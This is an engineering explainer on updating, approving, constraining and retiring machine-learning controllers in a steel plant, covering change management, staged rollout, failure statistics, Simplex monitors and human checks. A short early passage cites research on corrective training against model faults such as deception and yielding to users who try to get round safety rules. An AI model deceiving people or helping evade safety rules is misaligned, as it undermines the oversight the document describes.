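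Anthropic's account in December was more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly limited results with one model. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in closely related tests, but later reasoning training mostly erased the effect. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI.

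A model's earlier training also affects how it responds to correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models came to hold different values. A plant that reuses its corrective examples on the next base model therefore cannot assume that they will have the same effect.

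The most encouraging results come from Chen and colleagues, who used AI agents to design corrective training for ten known faults, including deception and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. The best methods reduced each fault, carried over to a test the agents had not used, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could repeatedly run public tests for all ten faults, and nobody has written such a test for bad advice about one particular furnace.

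These results can be reconciled, because corrective training can carry over to new situations if the examples are good and varied. Kutasov and colleagues found that leaving out one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its principles better, raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1 to 19 per cent. Developers can't yet predict whether a set of examples will work, so they have to test the model in situations that differ from the training.

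The steel works can follow the same practice. If it trains an on-site assistant not to give relighting instructions when there may be unburnt gas in the furnace, the training examples should explain the danger of an explosion. The steel works should then test the assistant with questions about other trapped gases and other equipment, and keep those questions out of the training data. Similarly, if the engineers train the burner network with two burners off, they should also test it with one and three off.

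### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Guarantee | Side effects | Small control models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule or filter | Works whenever the software recognises the trigger | Sudden jumps, conflicts between rules | Best first step | Filters miss rewordings |
| Changed prompt | None | Can alter any answer | Does not apply | Best first step |
| Recalibration | None outside the measured conditions | Can worsen conditions with a different error | Good for soft sensors | Rarely useful |
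| Fine-tuning | None | Newly wrong cases anywhere | Good if old examples are available | Useful, but may not carry over |
| Provable repair | Every listed input meets its requirement | Unlisted inputs can get worse | Good for precisely known faults | Only models that sort texts, so far |
| Other weight editing | None | Can build up over many edits | Experimental | A few stubborn facts |
| Full retraining | None | Newly wrong cases anywhere | Good if the archive survives | Only the developer can do it |
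| Replacement | None | Anything may change | When smaller corrections fail | Usual for hosted models |

For the burner fault, the works should add the output rule this week and start collecting examples of a nearly empty furnace. Once it has enough, it can fine-tune the network on old and new examples together and list every stored test case that the network got right before and now gets wrong. If any of these cases are dangerous, the engineers can try a provable repair of the last layer that protects them. They should keep the output rule even after a successful repair, because it takes almost no effort to keep and still works if the repair is incomplete.

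## Approving and installing a changed model

Suppose the works has fine-tuned its burner network on examples of a nearly empty furnace and saved the result as version 3.2. Its parent company runs version 3.1 on four similar furnaces, each with a temporary output rule that keeps the air high enough. The table shows how version 3.2 goes from a file on a test computer to controlling all four furnaces. The times and limits are imaginary, and the times add up to 26 weeks.

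| Step | Time | Condition for going on | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change request | 1 week | A named manager authorises the work | Version 3.1 stays, with its output rule |
| Impact analysis | 2 weeks | An independent engineer accepts the list of hazards and tests | Rewrite the analysis or drop the change |
| Stored tests | 1 week | The fault is gone and no newly wrong case is dangerous | Back to training |
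| Simulation | 2 weeks | No unsafe flame in 10,000 simulated shifts | Back to training |
| Hardware test rig | 2 weeks | Targets arrive on time, and every staged breakdown ends in a clean switch to the fallback controller | Correct the software or settings |
| Shadow running | 6 weeks | Engineers can explain every difference of more than 1 percentage point of air | Stop recording; the furnace never noticed |
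| Advisory use | 3 weeks | Operators find no dangerous suggestion | Remove the suggestions from the screen |
| One furnace | 6 weeks | Exhaust oxygen, steel temperature and operator overrides are no worse than before | Switch to the fallback controller, then reload 3.1 |
| The other three | 3 weeks | The same, with a week between furnaces | Reload 3.1, with its output rule, on every furnace |

CISA and its partners advise owners to test first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant.

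### Why a change needs permission

In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, causing an explosion that killed 28 people. Process engineers now treat a change as a hazard until someone has assessed it, a practice called management of change.

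OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, made this practice compulsory for sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals in its rule *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). DOE's *Management of Change* (2004) reproduces the rule. Before any change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule would not normally cover the furnace, because it exempts fuel that a site burns only for its own use. The works can still use the five points as its form.

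The rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification as the old one. The works should still require a change request whenever the hash of the weights changes, because a specification that gives only average accuracy does not cover how the network behaves in a nearly empty furnace. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that version 3.2 is exempt, since it has the same 38 inputs, the same outputs and a better average accuracy. The output rule needed a request too, even though an engineer could write it in an afternoon.

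IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a stricter procedure. It suits the burner network well, although the network is not a safety system. CASS (2023), a guide for assessors of such systems, lists the evidence to look for. The change request must state the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then identifies the affected parts of the software, the documents to update and the tests to run. The developers return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects, which for version 3.2 is the choice of training data. They retest the changed parts, then the parts those could affect, and revalidate the complete system.

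CASS treats even a new compiler optimisation setting as a significant modification, because it can alter what the program does without any change to the source code. New model weights surely deserve the same treatment. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* adds that someone competent and independent of the analysis should approve it.

Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that standards require an impact analysis but do not explain how to do one. They report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months and even years. Their method starts from records that link each requirement to its code and tests.

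A neural network has no such links. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that training data added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against other risks. Anyone analysing version 3.2 therefore has to treat every operating condition as affected, but can still sort the possible errors by consequence. Too much air wastes gas, while too little can leave unburnt gas in the furnace, so the tests should concentrate on low air settings.

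### From the test computer to the furnace

The stored tests take minutes to run. Engineers spend most of that week examining the newly wrong cases.

The simulator imitates the furnace, so each decision by the network changes the readings it receives next. The Indian edition of TR 5469 recommends checking a simulator before relying on it. A good check is to run the faulty version 3.1 first. If the simulated flame stays clean in a nearly empty furnace, the simulator does not model the physics relevant to this correction.

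The hardware rig has a spare server and a spare controller of the types used on the furnace, connected to a computer that supplies simulated sensor readings. It can reveal delays that a simulator leaves out. Engineers unplug the network cable, freeze a sensor reading and restart the server mid-shift to see whether the fallback controller takes over each time.

In shadow running, version 3.2 receives live readings from the furnace, and the software records its targets without sending them to the controllers. Over six weeks, it makes 60,480 decisions. If 1 per cent of them differ from version 3.1's by more than a point, the engineers have about 600 differences to explain, which they can group by load and steel size. The furnace might not run nearly empty in those weeks, so operators should arrange a shift in which it does.

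Shadow running cannot show how the new network would change the furnace's state, because version 3.1 is still in control. Testing that requires letting the new network control the furnace. For example, a network that sets the air half a point higher every minute could, after an hour, bring the furnace to a state that never occurred under version 3.1.

Advisory use comes close to this but leaves the decision with a person. The screen shows the new network's target whenever it differs clearly from the old network's, and the operator accepts or rejects it. A very high acceptance rate is only weak evidence in the new network's favor, because operators may have stopped checking.

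When version 3.2 takes over the first furnace, its targets must at first stay within 2 points of version 3.1's. The engineers widen this limit over the six weeks. CISA and its partners also want owners to set thresholds for returning to control without AI. Here the fallback controller might take over if exhaust oxygen stays below 1 per cent for 30 seconds.

A hosted model can go through similar steps if its supplier runs both versions at once. Microsoft lets customers with reserved capacity set up the replacement alongside the old model, test it, move their traffic and delete the old one. They can instead have Microsoft move the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves no time to compare the two. On ordinary deployments, one upgrade setting replaces the model as soon as Microsoft names a new default version. A plant should avoid that setting, because the change could happen mid-shift.

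### A faulty update that went to everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers around the world. The file made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st value where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights as a result.

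CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its program, but the company sent the data files that the program reads to everyone at once. It has since begun to release them in stages. A model's weights are also a data file that an existing program reads, and a procedure written for "software changes" may not mention them, so a plant could install new weights without applying its controls.

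Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to restart them by hand. Returning to version 3.1 should therefore not depend on the new version or its server working. The fallback controller meets this condition because it runs on the level 1 controllers.

Staging works best against faults that appear quickly. If a supplier with 2,000 furnaces had installed a faulty file like CrowdStrike's on 20 of them first, the other 1,980 would have escaped. Staging is unlikely to catch a fault that spoils one decision in 10 million. At 1,000 decisions a day per furnace, the first 20 furnaces would take 500 days on average to produce a single case, and no supplier will wait that long between stages.

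### How many hours without a failure are enough

If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the works needs enough hours to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 ÷ r

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that work continuously into four safety integrity levels. The lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, does not let owners assume a lower failure rate for an ordinary control system, and this restriction applies to the burner network.

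| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Hours needed without a failure | One furnace | 100 furnaces | 2,000 furnaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years | 2 months |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years | 17 years |

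One failure raises the requirement for level 1 from 300,000 to about 474,000 hours. The company's four furnaces would take eight and a half years to accumulate even 300,000 hours. Six weeks of shadow running on one furnace, with no dangerous target, show only that such targets occur less than once every two weeks.

The columns for many furnaces assume that all of them run the same weights under similar conditions, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that operators notice and report every failure. Real fleets often break these assumptions. A large total of operating hours can also provide very little evidence about the condition that led to the correction. Suppose that condition is running nearly empty with two burners off, and it occurs for one hour in 500. It would then account for only 600 of 300,000 hours. If the network did not fail in those 600 hours, the company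 could conclude only that it fails less than once in 200 hours under that condition.

A computer could easily run 300,000 simulated hours for version 3.2. Those hours would count as much as hours on a real furnace only if the simulator included everything that can happen to one, but its builders can include only what they have thought of.

Changing a model may reset its count of operating hours to zero. The hours logged on version 3.1 are evidence about that version's weights, and version 3.2 could fail where 3.1 never did. The output rule is an exception, because hours logged outside the rule's condition still count. For a retrained network, *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how an assessor can carry over part of the old record. How much depends on how confident the assessor already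 is that the new system is better, and that confidence needs its own evidence.

### Reusing earlier evidence

Such evidence can come from a mathematical proof that the outputs of the old and new networks never differ by more than a stated amount. Suppose a program calculates that, over some range of readings, version 3.1 sets the air between 40 and 70 per cent and version 3.2 sets it between 41 and 71. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between −29 and +31 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the program instead tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, it might find that version 3.2 is always 0.5 to 1.5 points higher.

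In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) used this method to compare networks of a few hundred to a few thousand units with copies whose weights they had rounded to 16 bits. Their program was orders of magnitude faster than tools that analyse one network at a time, and it proved many more of the limits they tested.

Incremental verification reuses the work of an earlier proof. To prove that a network never sets the air too low, a program splits the problem into cases and keeps splitting the difficult ones until it can settle each one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that saves the splits that worked and starts from them when the network changes. On average, this was 3.8 times as fast as starting over for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units, and 2.4 times as fast for image networks of up to several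 thousand units.

The burner network is small enough for both methods, but it has 38 inputs, while the aircraft networks have five. The image proofs covered only slight changes to individual pictures. Rounding also alters a network much less than fine-tuning does, and the old proof helps less the more the two versions differ. Engineers could realistically prove that versions 3.1 and 3.2 agree closely around a few thousand recorded furnace states. The old hours would then be good evidence for those states, and the engineers could focus their testing on the rest.

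### Standards for AI in safety systems

TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does and by how well existing safety methods cover it. The burner network belongs to usage level C, for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A neural network usually falls into class II, where existing standards cover only part of the problem and engineers have to add other methods, or class III, for which the report identifies no adequate methods. At levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development. A burner network that retrained itself in service would fit only if engineers could isolate it so that it had no effect on safety, which would place it in level D.

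TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for going further is that the general safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards and the second as guidance. The third has worked examples. Comments on the third part's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

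In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety system today would have to explain why. But at some point, he might have to explain why he had not used it. Until TS 22440 is published, a plant can voluntarily apply the modification procedure of IEC 61508 to its models, with extra tests for cases that the old model got right and the changed model gets wrong.

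### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a more developed way to handle repeated updates. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes together with the device. The maker sets out these changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

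In a plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and install each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided that it finds at least as many tumours as before in a fixed set of test images. The maker can release the new version without another application if it passes, and keeps the old version if it fails. Any change outside the plan needs a new approval.

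TR 5469 suggests something similar, a "model change protocol" that engineers write during development. It would list the events that could call for a change, such as detected anomalies, and the response to each. For the burner network, it might allow one retraining a year with the same inputs, network structure and operating envelope. The company could then skip the request and impact analysis, which take three weeks, and perhaps the three weeks of advisory use if the new version stays close to the old one. Skipping both would still leave 20 of the 26 weeks.

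A plant would have to adapt the medical scheme. Most plants have no equivalent of the FDA to approve the plan, so an independent safety assessor would have to do it. The plan needs live trials as well as a fixed test set, because nobody can label air settings once and reuse them for years, as doctors can with scans. It should also lapse when the company changes the burners or the fuel, because its limits were set for the furnace before the change.

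### Freezing or updating

CISA and its partners tell owners to update their models regularly and keep refining them with new plant data, which should improve precision and reduce false alarms. A safety engineer would ask what justifies changing a model that works. TR 5469 mentions retraining as a remedy for drift, but also warns that continuous improvement moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

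The failure count supports the safety engineer's position. If the company updates the network every year, its four furnaces run each version for a total of about 35,000 hours. Even with no failures in that time, the company could conclude only that the network fails less than once in 11,700 hours. That upper limit on the failure rate is more than eight times the maximum allowed in the lowest IEC 61508 band. The engineers would also spend half of every year on approvals.

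Myklebust and colleagues point out that leaving a model unchanged also carries risk. When a frozen network drifts, its operating record becomes less valuable too, because the furnace behaved differently during those hours.

The company should regularly update a model that predicts when a fan bearing will wear out, because the model doesn't control any valves, an inspection soon shows whether its prediction was correct, and staff can restore the old version in minutes. It should leave the burner network unchanged as long as the furnace, the fuel and the range of steel stay the same and the network's measured performance remains acceptable. If any of these conditions no longer holds, or someone discovers a dangerous fault that a simple rule cannot contain, the company should update the network despite the six months of work.

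The company can follow much of the official advice without installing a new model. Its engineers can retrain the network every year on a test computer, compare the result with the version in service, and start the approval process only if the improvement justifies it. The company can install security patches on the server on a separate schedule, running the stored tests after each one to confirm that the unchanged weights still give the same targets.

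## Operating safely with a model that cannot be changed

Some models stay in use long after engineers find a fault in them. Suppose a second mill bought its burner network from a supplier that has since closed. The network sometimes cuts the air too far at light loads, but the engineers don't know which readings cause this, so they can't write a precise output rule. They have no data to retrain the network, and they can't replace the server until an outage in two years. Until then, they have to restrict what the network can do.

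### Restricting the network

| Option | On the furnace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating envelope | The network runs only when the furnace is at least a third full | No gas saving at light loads |
| Limit the size of its moves | Air targets must stay between 46 and 75 per cent | Wasted gas wherever a lower setting is right |
| Limit their speed | Air may fall by at most 1 point a minute | Slower response to real changes |
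| Disable one function | The network sets the gas, and a fixed ratio sets the air | Part of the gas saving |
| Demote it to advice | Operators enter the targets they accept | Operators' time |
| Switch to the fallback controller | The network is off | The whole gas saving |

Engineers can set most of these limits in the level 1 controllers without changing the network or its server, usually while the furnace runs.

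The speed limit should apply only to decreases in air, because too little air leaves unburnt gas in the furnace. If the network wrongly cuts the air by 20 points, the change takes 20 minutes, and an operator has that long to notice a smoky flame. For gas, the limit should apply only to increases, because adding gas too fast has the same effect as cutting the air.

Narrowing the model's operating envelope is usually the cheapest choice when engineers know roughly where the fault occurs. Craig and colleagues report a 5 per cent saving. At that rate, a typical mill that ran on its fallback controller for two years would burn about 3.2 million cubic metres of extra gas. If the fallback controller ran only when loads were light, and they were light a tenth of the time, the mill would burn at most a tenth of that extra gas.

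Having the model advise operators, who then enter its targets by hand, works better for slower decisions. The burner network issues new targets 1,440 times a day, more than anyone could enter, so the screen would have to show only the larger changes.

### The Simplex arrangement

A fixed limit restricts the network even when the furnace is in no danger. Engineers can instead let the network act freely until the furnace approaches a dangerous state, and then take control away from it. This is called Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version for plants that cannot stop for an upgrade. One of its examples is a factory that never adopted a better process because the last change to its control program had shut down the line.

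On the furnace, Simplex would work like this:

1. The network and the fallback controller both read the sensors and calculate targets.
2. A monitor, which is a short program in the level 1 controllers, checks whether the fallback controller could still bring the furnace back to a safe state.
3. While it could, the network's targets go to the valves.
4. If the furnace nears the point where recovery would fail, or the network's targets stop arriving, the monitor hands control to the fallback controller.
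5. The monitor returns control to the network only after the furnace is well inside the safe range.

The monitor checks the state of the furnace, so it doesn't have to check whether the network's targets are correct. The fallback controller doesn't have to perform as well as the network. Sha and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's oxygen mask, which keeps passengers alive but can't replace a pressurised cabin. Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a similar pairing in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's.

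Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the method on a neural network of 769 weights that balances a pendulum upright. They first estimated the region from which a simple controller could always recover the pendulum, then had the monitor calculate

instability index = xᵀPx

Here x lists the pendulum's angles and speeds, measured from perfect balance, and P is a table of numbers chosen so that the index is 1 at the region's edge. At perfect balance, the index is 0. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1 and back to the network only when it fell below 0.1, so that control did not flip back and forth. When the researchers disturbed the pendulum, the network drove it towards a fall, and the simple controller recovered it.

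One bad command could in principle move the pendulum from inside the region to a state from which it cannot recover, so the monitor should check where the next command will lead. Nesti and colleagues left out this check because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. A furnace changes far more slowly than a pendulum, which leaves time for the check.

### Trials with learned controllers

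The Yokogawa controller on ENEOS Materials' distillation column has the longest industrial record. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, says the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems. Operators first spent six months reviewing its suggestions and entering those they accepted. It then took direct control within rule-based limits, while the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action until certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators can stop it at any time. Yokogawa (2022) also lists planned responses to an AI malfunction among the safety measures.

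The controller cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. A Yokogawa executive told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant. All these accounts come from the owner and the supplier, and none includes how often the limits blocked a move. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much of the good record is due to the model and how much to its limits. Manual control, the fallback, is also laborious, since operators used to adjust two valves on this column about every 15 minutes.

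The X-62A, a US Air Force test aircraft, comes closer to full Simplex. The Air Current, an aviation publication, describes its safety system, which dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a pilot. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Engineers could then change the rest quickly. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights.

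Pilots never used their own safety switch during the AI's mock dogfights, but this does not show how often the automatic safety system took over. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after the system takes over, the situation still seems to get worse at first and then slowly improve. Furnace operators would also need to know that a fallback controller may seem to be failing at first, or they might override one that was working correctly.

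Other trials are smaller. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft with a neural collision-avoidance planner from Boeing, a backup planner and a monitor from Collins Aerospace. The tests included an intentionally defective network, and a mill could run a similar test on its simulator. In October 2025, a learned controller from the University of Würzburg turned a small satellite in orbit to a chosen orientation. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) says controllers trained by reinforcement learning remain rare in process plants because nobody has a way to certify them.

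### The temperature at which control must pass over

The furnace's exhaust warms the incoming air in a heat exchanger. Suppose the safety instrumented system shuts off the gas when this air reaches 550 °C, to protect the exchanger. A bad decision by the network can heat the air by 3 °C a minute. The monitor's probe sits in a thick protective tube, so detection takes two minutes, and transferring control takes another minute. The probe may also read 4 °C too low.

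switching limit = trip − rate of rise × (detection time + transfer time) − sensor error

This gives a limit of 550 − 3 × (2 + 1) − 4 = 537 °C. If the probe reads 4 °C low, the air is at 541 °C when the reading passes the limit. The air reaches 547 °C by the time the monitor detects this and 550 °C as the fallback controller takes over.

Years later, the probe has aged and its error has doubled to 8 °C. If nobody changes the limit, the air may be at 545 °C when it passes. It then reaches the trip temperature in 1 minute 40 seconds, before the monitor detects anything, and the furnace shuts down. The engineers have to lower the limit or speed up the response.

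| Situation | Calculation | Switching limit |
|---|---|---|
| New probe | 550 − 3 × 3 − 4 | 537 °C |
| Error doubles | 550 − 3 × 3 − 8 | 533 °C |
| Error doubles, but a thinner tube cuts detection to one minute | 550 − 3 × 2 − 8 | 536 °C |
| Error doubles, but a limit on gas moves holds the rise to 2 °C a minute | 550 − 2 × 3 − 8 | 536 °C |
| Both improvements | 550 − 2 × 2 − 8 | 538 °C |

The formula assumes that the air stops heating as soon as the fallback controller takes over. If stored heat adds another 3 °C, the engineers should subtract that as well. They also need an allowance for the safety system's own probe, which may read high and trip the system early.

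### Keeping the safety system separate

The monitor is part of the control system and helps keep the furnace running. The safety instrumented system, which stops the furnace when control has failed, needs its own probe, computer and gas valve. The network must not be able to change or disable the trip.

Suppose the control system lets the air get too hot once in 10 years, and the safety system fails to act one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the exchanger overheats once in 1,000 years. Now suppose they share a probe, and a low reading from it causes one in ten of the control failures. The safety system gets the same low reading in those cases and doesn't act, so the exchanger overheats about once in 92 years.

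Separate equipment can still share a design fault. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the burner network therefore cannot act as a safety system for the first.

Engineers also choose a safety system on the assumption that it will rarely have to act, often less than once a year. A network that drove the air to 550 °C every week would break this assumption even if the trip worked each time.

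The safety system does not prevent many other kinds of harm. Steel that leaves the furnace 30 °C too cool may roll badly, but it does not set off a trip. If a network wastes 2 per cent of the gas, a typical mill loses about 650,000 cubic metres a year. An exchanger that runs at 545 °C for months may wear out early without reaching the limit. When an operator follows bad advice from a language model, the safety system acts only if the furnace then crosses one of its limits. The mill needs to check for these problems separately, for example by tracking gas used per tonne of steel and the hours the exchanger spends above 530 °C.

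### What the restrictions cost

Lowering the switching limit from 537 to 533 °C would make a healthy furnace cross it far more often. Suppose the air normally averages 528 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the monitor takes a reading every minute. If the readings follow a bell curve and are independent, a healthy furnace crosses 537 °C about twice a year and 533 °C about nine times a day. Real crossings, like drift alarms, come in clusters, so the mill would see fewer but longer episodes.

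If each false switch leaves the fallback controller in charge for half an hour, nine a day add up to 4.5 hours, and the mill loses almost a fifth of the network's saving, or about 300,000 cubic metres of gas a year. Other plants have larger savings to lose. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live trials at two sites, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites 14 to 21 per cent at a working data centre. One variant, Neural Simplex, reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the network, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). More simply, the mill could replace the probe, or lower its target air temperature by 4 °C and use a little more gas.

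Operators also learn to ignore the alarm when false switches are frequent. If a real emergency occurs twice a year, only about one alarm in 1,600 is real. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they want owners to know the ratio of false alarms to real ones. The mill should log ordinary switches silently and sound an alarm only if the air is still heating five minutes later, when an operator has something to do.

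Temporary limits can also become permanent. After the outage the mill has a new network, but nobody remembers why the air may fall by only 1 point a minute or wants to be the one to remove the limit. The new network then performs worse than it could, and the next one learns the same behaviour from its records. Each limit therefore needs a recorded reason, an owner and a review date. If the review is late, the limit should stay in force, because the model may still be faulty.

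### When the output is a sentence

Software can check whether 40 per cent air is below a limit of 46, but it has no similar check for a sentence telling an operator to relight a burner. Ordinary limits work on a language model when its output is a number. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) cites work in which a language model helped adjust a servo motor's controller in real time, within imposed safe ranges.

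A second model can check the first one's answers, but it will miss some errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that change cloud computing systems, says that checks for mistakes of meaning remain probabilistic. Suppose operators ask 200 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the dangerous answers and blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones, a dangerous answer still gets through about once every 50 days. The checker also blocks about 22 harmless answers for every dangerous one it catches.

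Simplex is hard to apply to a conversational assistant, because nobody can calculate the point at which a conversation becomes unrecoverable. The mill can restrict the assistant's answers, for example by letting it show the manual page on relighting but not write its own procedure. It can also use interlocks to block dangerous actions. A purge interlock keeps the gas valve shut until fans have blown fresh air through the furnace, whatever the assistant advises. Interlocks are the most reliable protection, but many operator actions don't have one.

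### Relying on a human check

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. They argue that operators understand the context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. An operator may also notice something no sensor measures, such as an odd smell. ENEOS Materials says its six-month review reduced the risk and helped operators understand the model.

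The same guidance warns that people can come to depend on an AI system, misinterpret its outputs and lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. A more accurate model can weaken the operator's check. If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong and an operator sees 20 a day, a wrong one appears every 50 days on average, and an operator who accepts everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The check can also come too late, as it would in the heat exchanger example if the operator took five minutes to respond.

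A human check is most useful when the operator has time and separate evidence. Comparing the model's figure for gas pressure with the gauge takes seconds and catches a misread table. Judging whether an answer sounds right adds little, because a language model's errors often sound plausible. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

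Engineers can measure how well the check works by slipping wrong suggestions into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators reject. If they reject 70 per cent, the mill should plan for the other 30 per cent to reach the furnace. The second mill should handle its faulty network by using the fallback controller at light loads and limiting how fast the air can fall at other times. Operators can then concentrate on slower problems that the limits don't cover, such as steel that comes out too cool.

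## Taking a model out of service

A plant can keep using a faulty model with limits and fallback controllers, but these use extra gas and need attention every year, so it should eventually remove the model. An operator who distrusts a predictive controller can switch it off, as many have, but the software stays on the server with its connections intact. Decommissioning is complete only when nothing in the plant depends on the model, the model can no longer reach the process, and the owner knows where every remaining copy is.

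### Setting the thresholds at installation

The steel works should write down the conditions for removing the burner network when it installs it. Ten years later, the people judging the network will have spent much of that time making it work, and nobody will remember how much gas the furnace used before the network was installed. The thresholds in this table are hypothetical.

| Ground for removal | What to record at installation | Threshold |
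|---|---|---|
| Fault that nobody can correct | Harm the works will accept | Restrictions keep the network off for a third of running hours |
| Lost accuracy | Operator overrides in the first three months | Overrides double, and retraining does not reduce them |
| Supplier retirement | End date, and time needed to approve a successor | No approved successor six months before the end date |
| Supplier failure | Who holds the files and can retrain the network | A year with nobody able to correct it |
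| Hardware without spares | Number of spare servers | The last spare goes into service |
| Changed plant | Operating envelope | A tenth of running hours outside the envelope |
| Upkeep costs more than the benefit | Gas used per tonne without the network | Saving below 1.8 per cent over a year |

The joint guidance by CISA and its partners includes a fictional business case in which an AI system that predicts generator failures must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. An owner could turn these targets into retirement criteria by specifying how much of each benefit can be lost before the system is retired. NIST's playbook for managing AI risks, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, includes thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system in routine monitoring.

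A typical mill burns 32.5 million cubic metres of gas a year, which costs $9.75 million at $0.30 a cubic metre. If the network's server, tests and share of an engineer's time cost $180,000 a year, the network has to save at least 1.8 per cent of the gas to pay for itself.

To measure the saving, the works has to run the furnace without the network for some shifts. Doing this for one eight-hour shift a week, or one shift in 21, uses about 77,000 cubic metres of extra gas a year, costing $23,000. If gas use per tonne typically varies by 4 per cent from shift to shift, 52 of these shifts are enough to measure the saving to within about 1.1 percentage points. The works could then distinguish a saving of 5 per cent from one of 1.8 per cent, but not 2 per cent from 1.8. It should choose the shifts at random, because operators would otherwise choose easy ones.

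### Removing the burner network

Suppose the saving has fallen to half a per cent and the works decides to return to the fallback controller permanently. Removing the model takes 26 weeks, as long as it took to approve version 3.2.

| Step | Time | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Find everything that uses the network's output | 4 weeks | Each user has a substitute or agrees to do without |
| Test the fallback controller | 2 weeks | It holds the furnace steady at full, light and nearly empty loads |
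| Retrain the operators | 4 weeks | Every crew has run a start-up and a full shift without the network |
| Run without the network | 13 weeks | Steel quality, emissions and safety trips stay within limits |
| Remove access and network routes | 1 week | No account, key or firewall rule for the network remains |
| Archive the records | 1 week | An engineer has restored the network from the archive and it passes its tests |
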